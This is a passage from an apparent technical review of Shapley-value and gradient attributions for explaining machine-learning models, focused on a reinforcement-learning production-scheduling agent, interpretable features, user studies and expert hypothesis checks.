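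An informative feature can still be redundant. *MinShap* (2026) shows that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once the others are known.

The conditional rule can also reveal that a model depends indirectly on a variable that is not an input. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, yet it received credit under the conditional rule because it is related to the inputs. A lender could similarly find that its model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that the developers deliberately left out. Simpler checks, such as correlating the attribute with the inputs, can also reveal this.

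A planner who asks why the agent switched to product 8 is asking about the agent, and that is a reason to use the marginal rule. Fischer and colleagues use DeepSHAP, which approximates marginal Shapley values. It runs the network only on real situations, but the values it approximates are defined using mixed ones. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP can rely on unrealistic data points when features depend on each other.

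### Signs of trouble and what to do about them

An easy way to check the marginal rule is to count the impossible states it uses. Suppose the station last made product 5 in the explained case and product 8 in the reference. Any subset that includes the input for only one of these products produces a state in which the station last made both products or neither. Half of all subsets do this, before counting conflicts between demand and stock.

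Such conflicts are common elsewhere too. *RelShap* uses rules from databases, such as the rule that a person's age determines their life stage. Across several datasets, an average of 64% to 74% of the subsets that standard estimators evaluated broke at least one such rule. Impossible states do no harm if the model behaves sensibly in them, so the next step is to check its outputs there. Because these states influence the attributions, a developer can also build a model whose attributions are deliberately misleading.

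Under the conditional rule, the typical warning sign is credit for an input the model doesn't use. Varying that input alone in many situations can test for this. If the output never changes, the attribution comes entirely from the input's relation to the other inputs. Nearly equal attributions for very different inputs are also suspicious, because the calculation may have found no matching case other than the one being explained.

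If impossible states are the problem, conditional sampling removes most of them, but it requires an estimate of how the inputs vary together. Aas and colleagues offer four ways to get one:

- assume that the inputs follow a joint bell curve
- keep each input's actual distribution and use the bell curve only for the relations between inputs
- give more weight to recorded cases that resemble the explained one in the known inputs
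- use this weighting when up to three inputs are known, and one of the bell-curve methods otherwise

None of these fits the factory's 103 recorded decisions well. With so few cases, close matches are scarce, and a bell curve poorly describes inputs that can only be 0 or 1. The factory simulation could supply many more situations. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tries large pretrained models for this kind of estimation, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops the statistical theory for continuous features.

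The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP may not solve the problem. Aas and colleagues found that TreeSHAP can be highly inaccurate with dependent features, and in Frye and colleagues' drug survey its results roughly followed the marginal ones.

A more modest remedy excludes only states known to be impossible. *RelShap* does this with rules from the database and needs no estimate of how the inputs vary together. Its developers tested it on an artificial loan model that used only age for every real applicant but responded to life stage in impossible combinations. KernelSHAP broke the age rule in 31.8% of subsets and an estimated conditional rule in 4.8%, while *RelShap* never did and always ranked age first. The test model was designed to expose methods that use impossible states, so the difference might be smaller with an ordinary model. A wrong rule, such as one inferred from too little data,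 would also distort the attributions.

Grouping dependent inputs avoids part of the choice between the two rules. Aas and colleagues suggest reporting the sum of related features' attributions. For criticality, demand and buffer duration together get 2.5 points under either rule. Grouping also limits the errors caused by unused inputs. *Shapley Sets* (2023) reports that adding an unused but dependent feature made the conditional attributions of the other features less accurate, whereas a method that grouped it with the features it depends on left the others unchanged. However, grouping prevents a planner from seeing whether demand or stock mattered more.

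When both the model and the data matter, it makes sense to report attributions under both rules. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the Shapley value to show the two influences separately. In a simple report, two columns are enough. The alarm would have 0 in the marginal column and 0.83 in the conditional one, so a planner could see that the formula doesn't use the alarm but that the alarm is still a sign of high criticality.

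## Putting attributions into features that domain experts use

Every attribution so far has been for one of the model's own inputs. A planner who opens an explanation of the factory agent therefore sees rows such as `buffer_content_duration_prod5`, with the value 0.522 and an attribution. Even if the attribution is accurate, a planner who thinks of stock in hours can't do much with it.

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) argues that models are only as interpretable as their features. An attribution assigns a number to a feature, so a reader who can't reason with the feature can't use the number. Switching to a simpler model doesn't help if its explanation refers to the same features.

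Their argument comes from five projects with experts who had no background in machine learning. In one, social workers screened reports of possible child abuse to decide which to investigate. They saw a risk score from 1 to 20 and each feature's contribution to it. The model was a linear regression, which people usually consider easy to interpret, but it had more than 400 features. Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. The developers had created the features by hand and described them in plain English, but screeners still had trouble with phrases like "role of child is sibling is FALSE" and couldn't see why food aid would be related to risk.

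The features also caused trouble in the other four projects, which concerned online courses, cyberattacks, complications after heart surgery and satellite monitoring. This experience shows that poor features hinder experts, but not how much better experts would do with good ones.

Zytek and colleagues also searched 19 leading conferences and journals for machine-learning papers that mention interpretable features. Of the 106 papers they found, only 30 defined the term or gave a way to measure it. Seven of those 30 defined it roughly as features that a human had chosen or designed, a definition that the child-welfare features would have met. Only one paper measured interpretability in a user study.

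### Properties of a usable feature

Zytek and colleagues propose a list of properties instead of a single label, and they don't claim the list is complete. The table shows how seven of these properties apply to the factory.

| Property | What it requires | Factory example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Only words and codes that the reader knows | `buffer_content_duration_prod5` qualifies if planners call the product "5" |
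| Human-worded | The reader's natural way of putting it | "Stock of product 5 lasts 25 hours" qualifies, but the variable name doesn't |
| Understandable | A real quantity that the reader can reason about | Hours of stock qualify, but 0.522 doesn't |
| Meaningful | A reason to expect a connection with the output | Buffer duration qualifies, because low stock is a reason to make more |
| Abstract concept | A combination of simpler quantities that experts recognise | Criticality |
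| Trackable | A link to the raw data behind the value | Buffer duration qualifies if the planner can open the stock count and the final stations' schedules |
| Simulatable | Enough information to recalculate the value | Buffer duration qualifies if the explanation also states how the software projects consumption |

A readable name can still mislead. When the agent switched from product 5 to product 8, `next_24h_demand_prod5` was 0. This input counts only the demand that the buffer doesn't already cover, so 0 means there is enough in stock. A planner who knows that the final stations need several hundred units of product 5 tomorrow might instead conclude that the agent has the wrong data. "Still to make for the next 24 hours" would be a better name than "demand".

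The buffer fill level is easy to understand, but its connection with the output is less obvious. A planner would expect a full buffer to be a reason to stop production, but the agent can't stop. Each of its eight actions produces another lot, so the fill level can only affect which product comes next. An explanation that gives the fill level a large attribution should mention this limit. One of the child-welfare screeners had a similar problem with a feature that recorded missing dates of birth for two parents. The screener understood the feature but couldn't imagine why it would lower a child's risk.

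Which properties matter depends on the reader. Zytek and colleagues concluded that the screeners needed features that were meaningful, understandable and human-worded. The clinicians in the heart-surgery project were used to seeing a patient's full record, so they needed to trace each feature back to the measurements. A developer looking for a bug usually wants the network's inputs unchanged, because converting the values back into hours would hide a scaling error.

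### Translating the factory's inputs

Most of the work is undoing what the developers did to prepare the data, starting with the scaling. Fischer and colleagues report that the average demand for product 5 over the rest of the plan was exactly 1, which a planner could easily read as one unit. Their data don't include the conversion, so the table below assumes that 1 stands for 48 hours of stock or 3,000 units of demand. It translates some of the inputs from the decision to switch to product 8.

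| Network input | Value | What the planner reads |
|---|---|---|
| `next_24h_demand_prod5` | 0 | Product 5: nothing more to make for the next 24 hours |
| `buffer_content_duration_prod5` | 0.522 | Product 5: stock lasts about 25 hours |
| `next_24h_demand_prod8` | 0.191 | Product 8: about 570 units still to make for the next 24 hours |
| `buffer_content_duration_prod8` | 0.174 | Product 8: stock lasts about 8 hours |
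| `last_prod_type_is_prod5` and the seven similar inputs | 1 for product 5, 0 for the rest | The station last made product 5 |

The conversion affects only the label. The network still receives 0.174, so the attribution stays the same.

The last row of the table combines eight one-hot inputs into one. Developers use one-hot codes because many models can't take a category as an input, but the codes lead to odd explanations. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer and has separate inputs for "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". The explanation for a non-smoker could attribute the low risk both to being a non-smoker and to not being a smoker. Hwang and colleagues add up the attributions of all the codes to get one attribution for the original feature. If "last made product 5" had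 an attribution of −0.10 and "did not last make product 8" had −0.05, the planner would see −0.15 for the last product made.

Numbers are often easier to understand as ranges if the limits are meaningful. The screeners relied on age groups such as infant, toddler and teenager, which follow a child's development. Ranges of equal width are easy to compute but rarely match the distinctions experts make. For buffer duration, sensible limits would be 30 minutes (where the agent's low-stock penalty starts), the end of the current shift, and 24 hours (where the first demand figure ends).

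Explanations should also mark values that the software filled in because the real ones were missing. The satellite experts asked for this after mistaking filled-in readings for real ones. If the factory's stock counter failed and the software kept using the last count, the planner should see "4 hours (estimated, last count at 6:00)". Without the note, the planner might spend time trying to explain a decision caused by the broken counter.

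Some experts prefer the raw data to any feature. The security analysts had to investigate the internet addresses that a suspicious computer had tried to reach, so the relevant log entries were more useful to them than a count of failed requests. Clinicians found a patient's pulse over time more informative than its average. In the factory, clicking "stock lasts about 8 hours" could open the stock count and the final stations' schedules.

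The attribution itself also needs a unit. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* collected the views of cardiovascular healthcare professionals. Most participants liked SHAP charts, but several found the axis labels and units unclear at first, and one clinician said they didn't know what a SHAP value is. A short explanation cleared this up. If the explained output in the factory is a probability, "raised the probability of product 8 by 12 percentage points" is clearer than "+0.12". Participants also asked for normal ranges. In the factory, this would mean showing the usual stock of 4 hours next to the current 2.

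### Combining inputs into concepts

The remaining step, combining several inputs into one concept, needs the most care. Experts often think in such concepts. People who run online courses would rather hear about a student's participation than about hours of video and numbers of forum posts. Production planners might prefer "product 8 is critical" to separate figures for demand and stock.

Combining inputs can change the attributions even if the model stays the same. Suppose a controller starts a production lot only if demand is high, the buffer is low and the machine is free. All three conditions hold in the case being explained, and none holds in the reference case. The output rises from 0 to 1 only when the last of the three conditions becomes true. Each condition is last in a third of the possible orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

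Suppose the explanation combines high demand and a low buffer into "criticality is high". If the software recalculates the Shapley values with two conditions instead of three, each condition gets 1/2. The share of "the machine is free" rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although the controller has not changed.

Splitting a condition has the opposite effect. If a developer replaces "the machine is free" with "the machine is on", "the machine is staffed" and "the machine is empty", there are five conditions and each gets 1/5, so the three machine conditions add up to 3/5. The developer could therefore make the machine look more or less important by choosing how finely to describe it.

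The alternative is to add up the original attributions. Criticality then gets 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and the machine still gets 1/3.

| Method | High demand | Low buffer | Criticality is high | Machine is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate conditions | 1/3 | 1/3 | – | 1/3 |
| Combine, then recalculate | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Calculate, then add up | – | – | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Both ways of combining satisfy completeness. They give different results only when an interaction involves at least two inputs inside the group and at least one outside it. In the criticality formula, demand and buffer duration are the only inputs, so the group gets 5 points either way.

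Adding up the attributions within a group is better when some readers see the detailed version and others see the summary, because the two will agree. However, the total depends on how many inputs the developers happened to create for each concept. Recalculating the attributions with each group as a single feature makes sense when the parts of a group can't change separately, as with the eight codes for the last product made. Treating these codes as one feature also rules out impossible states in which the station last made two products.

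Recalculating can also save a lot of computation. The agent's 33 inputs could form ten groups, with one for each product's two demand figures and buffer duration, one for the fill level and one for the last product made. Ten groups have only 1,024 subsets, so with 100 background situations, their exact Shapley values would take about 100,000 runs of the network, or a tenth of a second at a million runs per second.

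A group's name can also be misleading. The demand formula from the example with dependent inputs has the same value as criticality in both the usual state and the case to explain, so the group of demand and buffer duration gets 5 points for both formulas. Calling this group "criticality" would wrongly suggest that the demand formula depends on stock. The agent's network might not depend on stock either, so "demand and stock of product 8" is a safer label.

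A developer who wants to use the word "criticality" can test whether it fits by doubling both the demand and the buffer duration of product 8. Criticality is the ratio of the two, so it stays the same. If the agent's probabilities change a good deal, the network responds to something other than that ratio.

Zytek and colleagues acknowledge that using features other than the model's own can make an explanation less faithful. They also warn about deliberate abuse. A developer of a model that predicts reoffending could put race into a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors", and nobody reading the explanation would notice that race raised the prediction. The best protection is to let readers expand a concept to see the attribution of each feature in it.

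### Changing the features before the calculation

All these translations start from attributions for the network's real inputs or groups of them. Altering the input values before running the attribution method is riskier, as Hwang and colleagues showed with Virginia census data and models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

For one person, SHAP gave age a weight of 0.99, the largest of any feature. Hwang and colleagues then divided the ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median age in its range, keeping the model and the SHAP software the same. Age's weight fell to 0.37, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

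They also trained a new model for each set of ranges. Age then moved by as much as 20 places for some people. (The data have only eight features, but the one-hot codes add many more rows to the ranking.) When age had ranked first, it often dropped by three to five places. These larger shifts are weaker evidence against SHAP than shifts found with a fixed model, which can only come from the explanation. A model trained on broad age ranges has less information about age and may rely on it less, so a correct explanation should change too.

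The criticality formula shows how this happens. Suppose the software rounds the buffer duration before it calculates Shapley values.

| Buffer duration used in the calculation | Demand | Buffer duration | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hours | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| One range from 1 to 5 hours, with every value replaced by 3 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Two ranges split at 3 hours, with values replaced by 1 and 5 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 11.2 |

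Every row uses the same formula. With a single range, the usual 4 hours and the current 2 hours both become 3, so buffer duration gets no attribution. With a split at 3 hours, the difference between the usual and current values grows from 2 hours to 4, and buffer duration becomes the most important feature.

A dishonest company could look for ranges that hide a feature's importance. Hwang and colleagues simulated this with an automatic search for the age limits that would push age as far down the importance ranking as possible. The search had to maintain a minimum fidelity, their term for the share of people for whom the attributions still add up to the model's original decision. Age became much less important in the attributions, while fidelity stayed above 88%. On a second task, predicting who has public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the attributed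 importance of race almost to zero.

Their fidelity measure is lenient because it requires only that the total fall on the right side of the decision. Completeness is a stricter check if one compares the sum with the model's output for the unrounded values. In the table, 2.67 and 11.2 both clearly differ from the actual rise of 5. But an auditor who receives only the rounded data can't make this comparison, so Hwang and colleagues recommend auditing the data preparation as well as the model.

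The factory can avoid the problem by calculating attributions from exact values and using ranges only in the text. The statement "Stock runs out this shift, which raised criticality by 2" is then faithful, because the 2 comes from the exact number of hours.

### What user studies have measured

Researchers who test explanations on people usually measure understanding, trust or the accuracy of decisions. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. Most studies of reworded attributions measure understanding and trust by asking participants for ratings.

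Experts tend to rate explanations in their own terms more highly. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts compared ways of explaining a model that analyses text. Charts with a SHAP value for each word did worse than all the new formats, and a chart organised by symptom with a short written summary did best. This supports grouping features, although the summary may also have contributed. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), a controlled study of 63 surgeons and physicians who prescribed blood products before operations, formats designed for clinicians scored higher for acceptance, trust and usability than raw SHAP charts.

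Experts may need less help than laypeople to interpret attributions. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared SHAP charts alone, charts with generic text, and charts with text that a language model wrote for the context. Laypeople's average understandability score rose from 1.55 with charts alone to 2.64 with generic text and 3.28 with contextual text. Medical experts could interpret the charts without the added context and preferred concise explanations. A planner with ten years on the line might likewise prefer a chart with five clearly named features to three paragraphs of text.

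In the largest of these comparisons, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 people judged seven scenarios with and without a language model's explanations of the charts. The explanations raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and self-rated trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such charts gained most. These improvements were modest, and the study did not test whether people had understood the model correctly.

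In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their rosters. Those who used the explanations more were also more satisfied, but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at them. The study didn't test whether the nurses interpreted the explanations correctly.

Higher trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians three types of explanation for a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. Attributions, calculated with Integrated Gradients, increased trust and understanding more than counterfactual or rule-based explanations did. This is encouraging for anyone who chooses attributions, as Fischer and colleagues did for the planners. However, all five patients in the study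 were at high risk and the model correctly flagged them, so the study didn't test whether clinicians would reject a wrong prediction.

### Whether decisions improve

The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and improved diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. Four of the 34 found no significant change in accuracy. These explanations concern images, so an expert can often compare a highlighted area with what is visible there, but a planner can't inspect an attribution for `buffer_content_duration_prod5` in the same way.

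Some results for explanations of tabular data are less favourable. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues in which people made less accurate decisions with LIME or SHAP explanations than with the raw data alone.

Lukassen and colleagues tested accounts, written by language models, of the SHAP values for a model that forecasts a household's electricity use. The accounts had scored highly for plausibility and clarity in earlier research, but they didn't improve readers' accuracy on any of five tasks. When readers judged how far off a forecast was, their accuracy was 41.7% with the data, the SHAP values and the model's error statistics, and 39.2% when the written account was added, a difference that could easily be chance. In another task, the accounts seemed to make it harder to notice when unusual input made a forecast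 unreliable. A control experiment suggested that adding text raised readers' confidence regardless of what it said.

The readers in this experiment were also language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for people. The result is therefore a reason to test written accounts on planners, but it doesn't prove that the accounts would fail. Written accounts might help language models less than they help people, since the models can already process a list of 33 numbers easily.

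Studies with clinicians have also tested written explanations, though these explained diagnoses rather than attributions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists were each assigned to see a model's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Truss and colleagues report that the step-by-step reasoning improved the radiologists' performance compared with the diagnosis alone.

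In an August 2026 study of skin conditions, however, clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images, and Digital Health Insights reports that they saw a prediction alone, a prediction with text from a language model, or similar example images. The language model's text made people more confident even when the model was wrong, and they often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. People also relied more on the AI if they saw the explanation before forming their own opinion.

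The difference may arise because a radiologist can check step-by-step reasoning against the image, but not a vague reason. If so, written accounts of attributions should include only facts that a planner can verify. A fixed template is enough, for example "Stock of product 8 lasts 2 hours instead of the usual 4, which raised criticality by 2." A language model could write a smoother sentence, but it might add that customers have ordered more than expected, which no attribution can show. If a factory uses a language model, the software should at least check every number in the text against the calculated attributions.

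None of these studies measures whether experts decide better when the same attributions are given for reworded features instead of raw ones. The factory could test this with three groups of planners. One group would see only the agent's choice, the second would also see attributions for the original inputs, and the third would see the choice with attributions for the reworded features. Some of the agent's choices should be bad, for example because the stock counter was stuck, and the planners would say whether they would accept each one. Asking them to choose a product before they see the agent's choice would show how often the explanation changes their minds, and in which direction.

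Asking the planners to predict what the agent would do in new situations could measure their understanding. The test should include roughly equal numbers of situations in which the agent chooses each product. The agent chose product 5 in most of the recorded decisions, so with a random sample a planner could get a high score by always answering "product 5".

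## Checking attributions against what experts expect

Fischer and colleagues wrote down what someone who knows the factory would expect from the agent, then computed the attributions and checked whether they matched those expectations. Many developers do this informally when they look at a chart and decide it makes sense. Writing the expectations down is better because a written prediction can be shown to be wrong.

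### The hypotheses and the workflow

The criticality hypothesis predicts that low stock of a product and high unmet demand for it push the agent towards making that product and away from making the others. The setup hypothesis predicts that having just made a product pushes the agent towards making it again, since switching takes effort. Both hypotheses follow from the agent's reward.

Fischer and colleagues allow an exception to each expectation. If another product is critical, having just made the current product may count against making it again. If no product is critical, the agent may continue a run to save a setup, even though the stock is high.

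Their workflow extends one that Tchuente and colleagues published in 2024 for explaining AI models in business. The team first obtains the trained network, or the closest substitute available. It then uses domain knowledge, the reward and summary statistics of the data to write hypotheses about the agent's behaviour. Finally, it computes attributions and compares them with the hypotheses. If they match, planners receive the hypotheses as the explanation and don't have to read dozens of plots.

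When the attributions don't match the experts' hypotheses, the team looks again at the data and at what people know about the factory. If these support the attributions, the hypotheses were incomplete, and the team revises them and tests them again, preferably on new data. If they don't, the team checks the assumptions of the attribution method and tries other methods. If the mismatch persists, the agent itself may be faulty, and its developers should investigate. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that an unreasonable explanation can come from either the method or the model, so it makes sense to check both.

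Only a mismatch leads to further checks, so an attribution that is wrong about the network but agrees with the hypotheses goes straight to the planners. Trying other methods after a mismatch also makes an accidental match more likely. If the hypotheses predict three signs, a useless method that produces signs at random has a 1 in 8 chance of getting all three right. With five such methods, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or about 49%.

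### What the attributions showed

In the 103 recorded decisions, the agent made only products 1, 5, 7 and 8. It made product 8 thirteen times and product 5 more than five times as often, including one run of 33 lots. It switched products only six times, so the data contain few examples of the choice planners are most likely to ask about.

The table gives the Input × Gradient attributions for each product's own inputs. A dash means the input's attribution was not among the ten largest for that product.

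| Input | Expected sign | Product 5 | Product 8 | Product 1 | Product 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its buffer duration | − | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Having just made it | + | +0.10 | – | +0.08 | – |
| Its demand, next 24 hours | + | – | +0.05 | – | +0.01 |
| Its demand, rest of the plan | + | +0.08 | +0.07 | – | −0.01 |

For product 5, the results fit both hypotheses well. The agent is less likely to choose product 5 when more of it is in stock, and more likely to choose it if it has just made it. Product 8's buffer duration has an attribution of +0.12, which also fits, because the agent can keep making product 5 when there is plenty of product 8.

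Surprisingly, demand for product 5 over the next 24 hours is not among the product's ten largest attributions, although it is half of the criticality formula. Scaling may be the reason, because this input averages only 0.063 on the network's scale, while demand for the rest of the plan averages 1. Input × Gradient multiplies the slope by the input's value, so the slope for the next 24 hours could be several times as steep as the slope for the rest of the plan and still produce a smaller attribution.

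Another result contradicts the criticality hypothesis. Product 6's buffer duration has an attribution of −0.06 for product 5, so a larger stock of product 6 counts against making product 5. Fischer and colleagues nevertheless list product 6 among the products whose full buffers favour making product 5.

For product 5, DeepSHAP and Input × Gradient agreed on the effects of the product's own stock and of having just made the product. Full buffers of products 1, 7 and 8 also favoured making product 5, while high 24-hour demand for product 8 counted against it. DeepSHAP supported both hypotheses for products 1 and 8 too. For product 7, which the agent made least often, it supported them in only one direction. A full buffer counted against making product 7, but a low one had almost no effect.

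Fischer and colleagues declined to interpret very small Input × Gradient values, which is reasonable for products 2, 4 and 6, whose attributions were all below 0.0001. They also considered product 8's values too low for a firm conclusion. But product 8's largest attribution is slightly larger than product 5's, so small values don't explain why product 8 lacks support for the setup hypothesis.

They then repeated the analysis for a second week, in which the agent made product 4 thirty-seven times and product 5 thirty times. They report that DeepSHAP again matched the hypotheses and Input × Gradient did not. However, the published values for Input × Gradient are inconclusive. For product 5, it gave −0.016 for product 5's own buffer duration and +0.026 for product 8's, both with the expected sign. For product 4, every value was below 0.000000005, smaller than the values they had declined to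 interpret in the first week.

### When either sign counts as a match

DeepSHAP's success in the second week depended on one of the exceptions to the criticality hypothesis. A fuller buffer of product 4 seemed to favour making more of it, although the hypothesis predicts the opposite. Fischer and colleagues accepted this because no other product was critical and the agent was saving setups. They would also have accepted the opposite result, as support for the hypothesis.

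The order of production allowed similar flexibility. Having just made product 5 counted in favour of making product 1 and against making product 8. They considered both effects consistent with the record, the first because product 1 had followed product 5, though only once, and the second because product 8 had followed it only twice.

Fixing the criticality of every product before looking at the attributions would make the test stricter. In one of their examples, the agent makes product 5 four times in a row, which they present as evidence that it avoids setups. But the criticality of product 5 was between 0.73 and 0.89 in these decisions, so the agent may have continued because product 5 was needed. The informative decisions are those in which another product is more critical than the one just made, because avoiding a setup then conflicts with making the most critical product.

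Even in those decisions, the exceptions don't follow from the reward. Suppose the agent compares product 5, which it has just made, with product 8, and uses this formula:

lead of product 5 = 3 × (1 if just made, otherwise 0) − 2 × criticality of product 8

Suppose the reference is a situation where the agent has just made a product other than product 5 and product 8 has a criticality of 0. If the criticality of product 8 is 1, the lead is 3 − 2 = 1 and the agent stays with product 5. If it is 2, the lead is 3 − 4 = −1 and the agent switches. Having just made product 5 has an attribution of +3 in both cases, and only the attribution for product 8's criticality changes, from −2 to −4. In the second case, the need for product 8 outweighs the advantage of avoiding a setup, but that advantage still favors product 5.

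The same reasoning applies to product 4 in the second week. If the agent kept making product 4 to save a setup, the credit should go to the input showing that product 4 was just made, not to the product's full buffer. A real network may not separate the two cleanly, since a long run of product 4 also fills its buffer. But an unexpected sign still shouldn't count as a match, and is a reason to look more closely at the network or the method.

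### Expectations taken from the same data

Some of the hypotheses came from the decisions the attributions were supposed to explain. Fischer and colleagues noticed that the agent made the products with low average stock and some unmet demand for the next 24 hours, and concluded that these inputs should matter. They also expected inputs about the four products the agent made to matter more than inputs about the other four.

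Agreement with such expectations is weak evidence about the network. Without access to the network, someone could calculate how strongly each input correlates with the agent's choices in the 103 decisions, and the results would match expectations based on those same decisions. The second week is a better test because the main hypotheses already existed by then.

The copied network adds further uncertainty. It disagreed with the original on five of the 103 decisions in the first week and two of the 67 in the second. Fischer and colleagues describe this as noise. Five errors are few, but they would matter a great deal if they occurred at the six switches. A list of the decisions on which the two networks disagreed would show whether they did.

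They acknowledge most of the study's limits. Experts have to write the hypotheses and compare them with the attributions by hand, and there is no precise rule for how large a deviation counts as a mismatch. They did not measure fidelity (also called faithfulness) or test the explanations on people. They add that attributions can't prove causal effects in the factory, that the workflow is untested in other industries, and that it needs a lot of data. They also warn that people prefer explanations that fit their worldview.

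That warning applies to their own comparison of methods. They preferred DeepSHAP partly for its plots and partly because it matched the hypotheses more often, but matching the hypotheses makes a method more plausible, not necessarily more faithful. A fidelity measure would have helped, though the choice of measure also matters. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

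### Why a plausible explanation can be unfaithful

An expert who looks at an attribution judges the model and the explanation together. A sensible pattern may mean that the model is sensible and the explanation faithful, but the explanation may also be hiding a flaw in the model. A pattern that looks wrong may come from a flawed model or from an unfaithful explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites the objection that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests only the model's accuracy.

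A faithful explanation of a bad model can look wrong to an expert. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that uses patient information in the background of a medical image to separate sick from healthy patients. An explanation that highlights the background does not match any doctor's idea of where the tumour is, but it correctly describes what the classifier does. A team that rejected this explanation as implausible would be discarding evidence that the classifier is flawed.

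Conversely, an explanation can be reassuring even when the model works differently. The demand formula from the example with dependent inputs, 0.625 × demand − 1.5, ignores stock, yet the conditional rule gives demand and buffer duration equal credit. A planner who saw these attributions would expect the result to change with the stock. If the stock fell from 2 hours to 1 while demand stayed at 12 units, criticality would double to 12, but the demand formula would still return 6.

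*How do I fool you?* (2019) studied this case with people who knew the field. The researchers built a model for bail decisions simple enough to read, so that they could ask participants whether they would trust the model itself. They then showed misleading explanations of it to 47 people, 16 of whom knew the bail process in depth and 31 of whom had some familiarity with it. The explanations could persuade participants to trust a model they would have rejected if they had seen how it worked.

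Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when an explanation has legal consequences. The danger is that a reassuring explanation, unlike an odd one, gives people no reason to investigate.

### What an expert's check can catch

Expert review is still useful if the explanation is faithful. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) calls faithfulness a prerequisite, then relies on users' judgement of plausibility to find errors in the AI's decisions. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises against using plausibility as the only measure.

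In the factory, an expert could notice that the agent relies on a stock figure that hasn't changed since Monday, or that it ignores a product known to be running out. Comparing attributions with expectations can also reveal simple programming errors. If the software had swapped the columns for products 5 and 8, the buffer duration labelled as product 5's would have had a positive attribution for making product 5. The actual value of −0.17 makes such a mix-up unlikely, a modest but useful result for a team that had to rebuild the network by hand.

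The result of the check depends on who carries it out. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which covers language models' explanations of their own answers, technical terms may convince a layperson of reasoning that a doctor may recognise as flawed. Fischer and colleagues left planners' feedback to a later stage, so the people who know the line best have yet to judge the explanations.

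However, experts' knowledge of their field doesn't show them how the network computes its output. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) treats agreement with accepted professional knowledge and faithfulness to the model as separate criteria. A planner can judge agreement by reading the explanation, but checking faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

### Other industrial controllers

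Researchers have checked other industrial agents in similar ways. Earlier work by Kuhnle and May on semiconductor manufacturing combined neural networks with more readable models, such as decision trees, to make learned control strategies more plausible. More recent studies mostly apply SHAP to a trained agent.

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, went further than the factory study by also testing the agent's behaviour directly. Their agent controls three compressors that supply a tool factory with compressed air, and used about 4% less energy than the existing controller on a representative day. They held the air pressure at one of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand step by step, and recorded what the agent did. At lower pressures, it increased the compressors'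 output as demand rose. With several compressors, the output rose in jumps as the agent switched on another one.

This kind of test uses no attribution method, so attribution errors cannot affect it. An engineer can compare the curve directly with how a compressor system should behave. But the test covers only the situations someone thought to try, and 33 inputs have far more combinations than a pressure, a few forecasts and three compressor levels.

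Bezold and colleagues also averaged the size of the gradients over 800 random situations and computed SHAP values for 120. Both methods ranked pressure first and, in most versions of the system, the nearest demand forecast second. In one version, SHAP but not the gradients ranked the level of a compressor above the forecast. The overall agreement is less robust evidence about the agent than Bezold and colleagues believe, because the agent responded almost linearly to pressure and forecast demand. In a linear model, a SHAP value is the slope multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, so the two methods rank features identically whenever the features vary equally.

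They also computed SHAP values for an agent after only five rounds of training. The level of one compressor ranked first, ahead of pressure, which they describe as "incorrectly identified as the most relevant input". But a barely trained network may depend most on that input. In that case, the attribution accurately described a bad agent, like the attribution that highlighted the background of the medical image. Repeating the direct test on the early agent, varying the compressor level and the pressure in turn, would have shown whether the agent depended more on the compressor level.

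*Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization* (Stobert, Lademann and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that runs the cooling system of a metal-processing plant. The agent reduced energy costs by 15.7% on a year of data not used in training. The SHAP analysis covers one hot September day from the training period and focuses on one chiller. Surprisingly, warmer water returning from the production machines made the agent less likely to switch the chiller on.

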